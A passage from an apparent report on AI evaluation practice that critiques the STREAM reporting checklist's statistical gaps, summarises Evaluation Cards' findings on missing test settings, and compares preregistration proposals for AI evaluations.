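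STREAM measures only how complete a report is, so a badly designed battery can get full marks. Its checklist includes uncertainty measures but not a correction for multiple tests. In one of its example answers, a model's risk level goes up if at least three of five conditions hold. The error rate of this count rule depends heavily on how correlated the conditions are. In another, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a capability is absent. A model whose true pass rate is exactly 60% would score below that about half the time, so the evaluator should compare the upper confidence limit with 60% instead of the score itself.

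*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collects existing results in a common format and flags what is missing. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the published record lacks at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation has reported results, so readers can seldom compare independent measurements. The cards leave commitments made before a run to preregistration systems, because the published material often contains no trace of them.

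| Proposal | Main subject | What it records before the run | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro | Experiments with AI agents | Models, prompts, pilot work, exclusions, tests and decision rule | Readers, reviewers and publishers |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Human uplift studies | A confidential plan | Independent reviewers at a government institute |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Reports on chemical and biological tests | Nothing itself, but asks whether the evaluators set thresholds in advance | Readers, or a third party for sensitive details |
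| Reuel and colleagues | Published results of all kinds | Nothing | Software that flags missing information |

The four proposals are fairly compatible. An institute could hold the sealed plan and count the submissions, the developer could follow STREAM in its report, and the cards could make missing settings visible across many reports. The registry would have to come first, because a reader of the finished report cannot tell how many other plans the evaluator had prepared.
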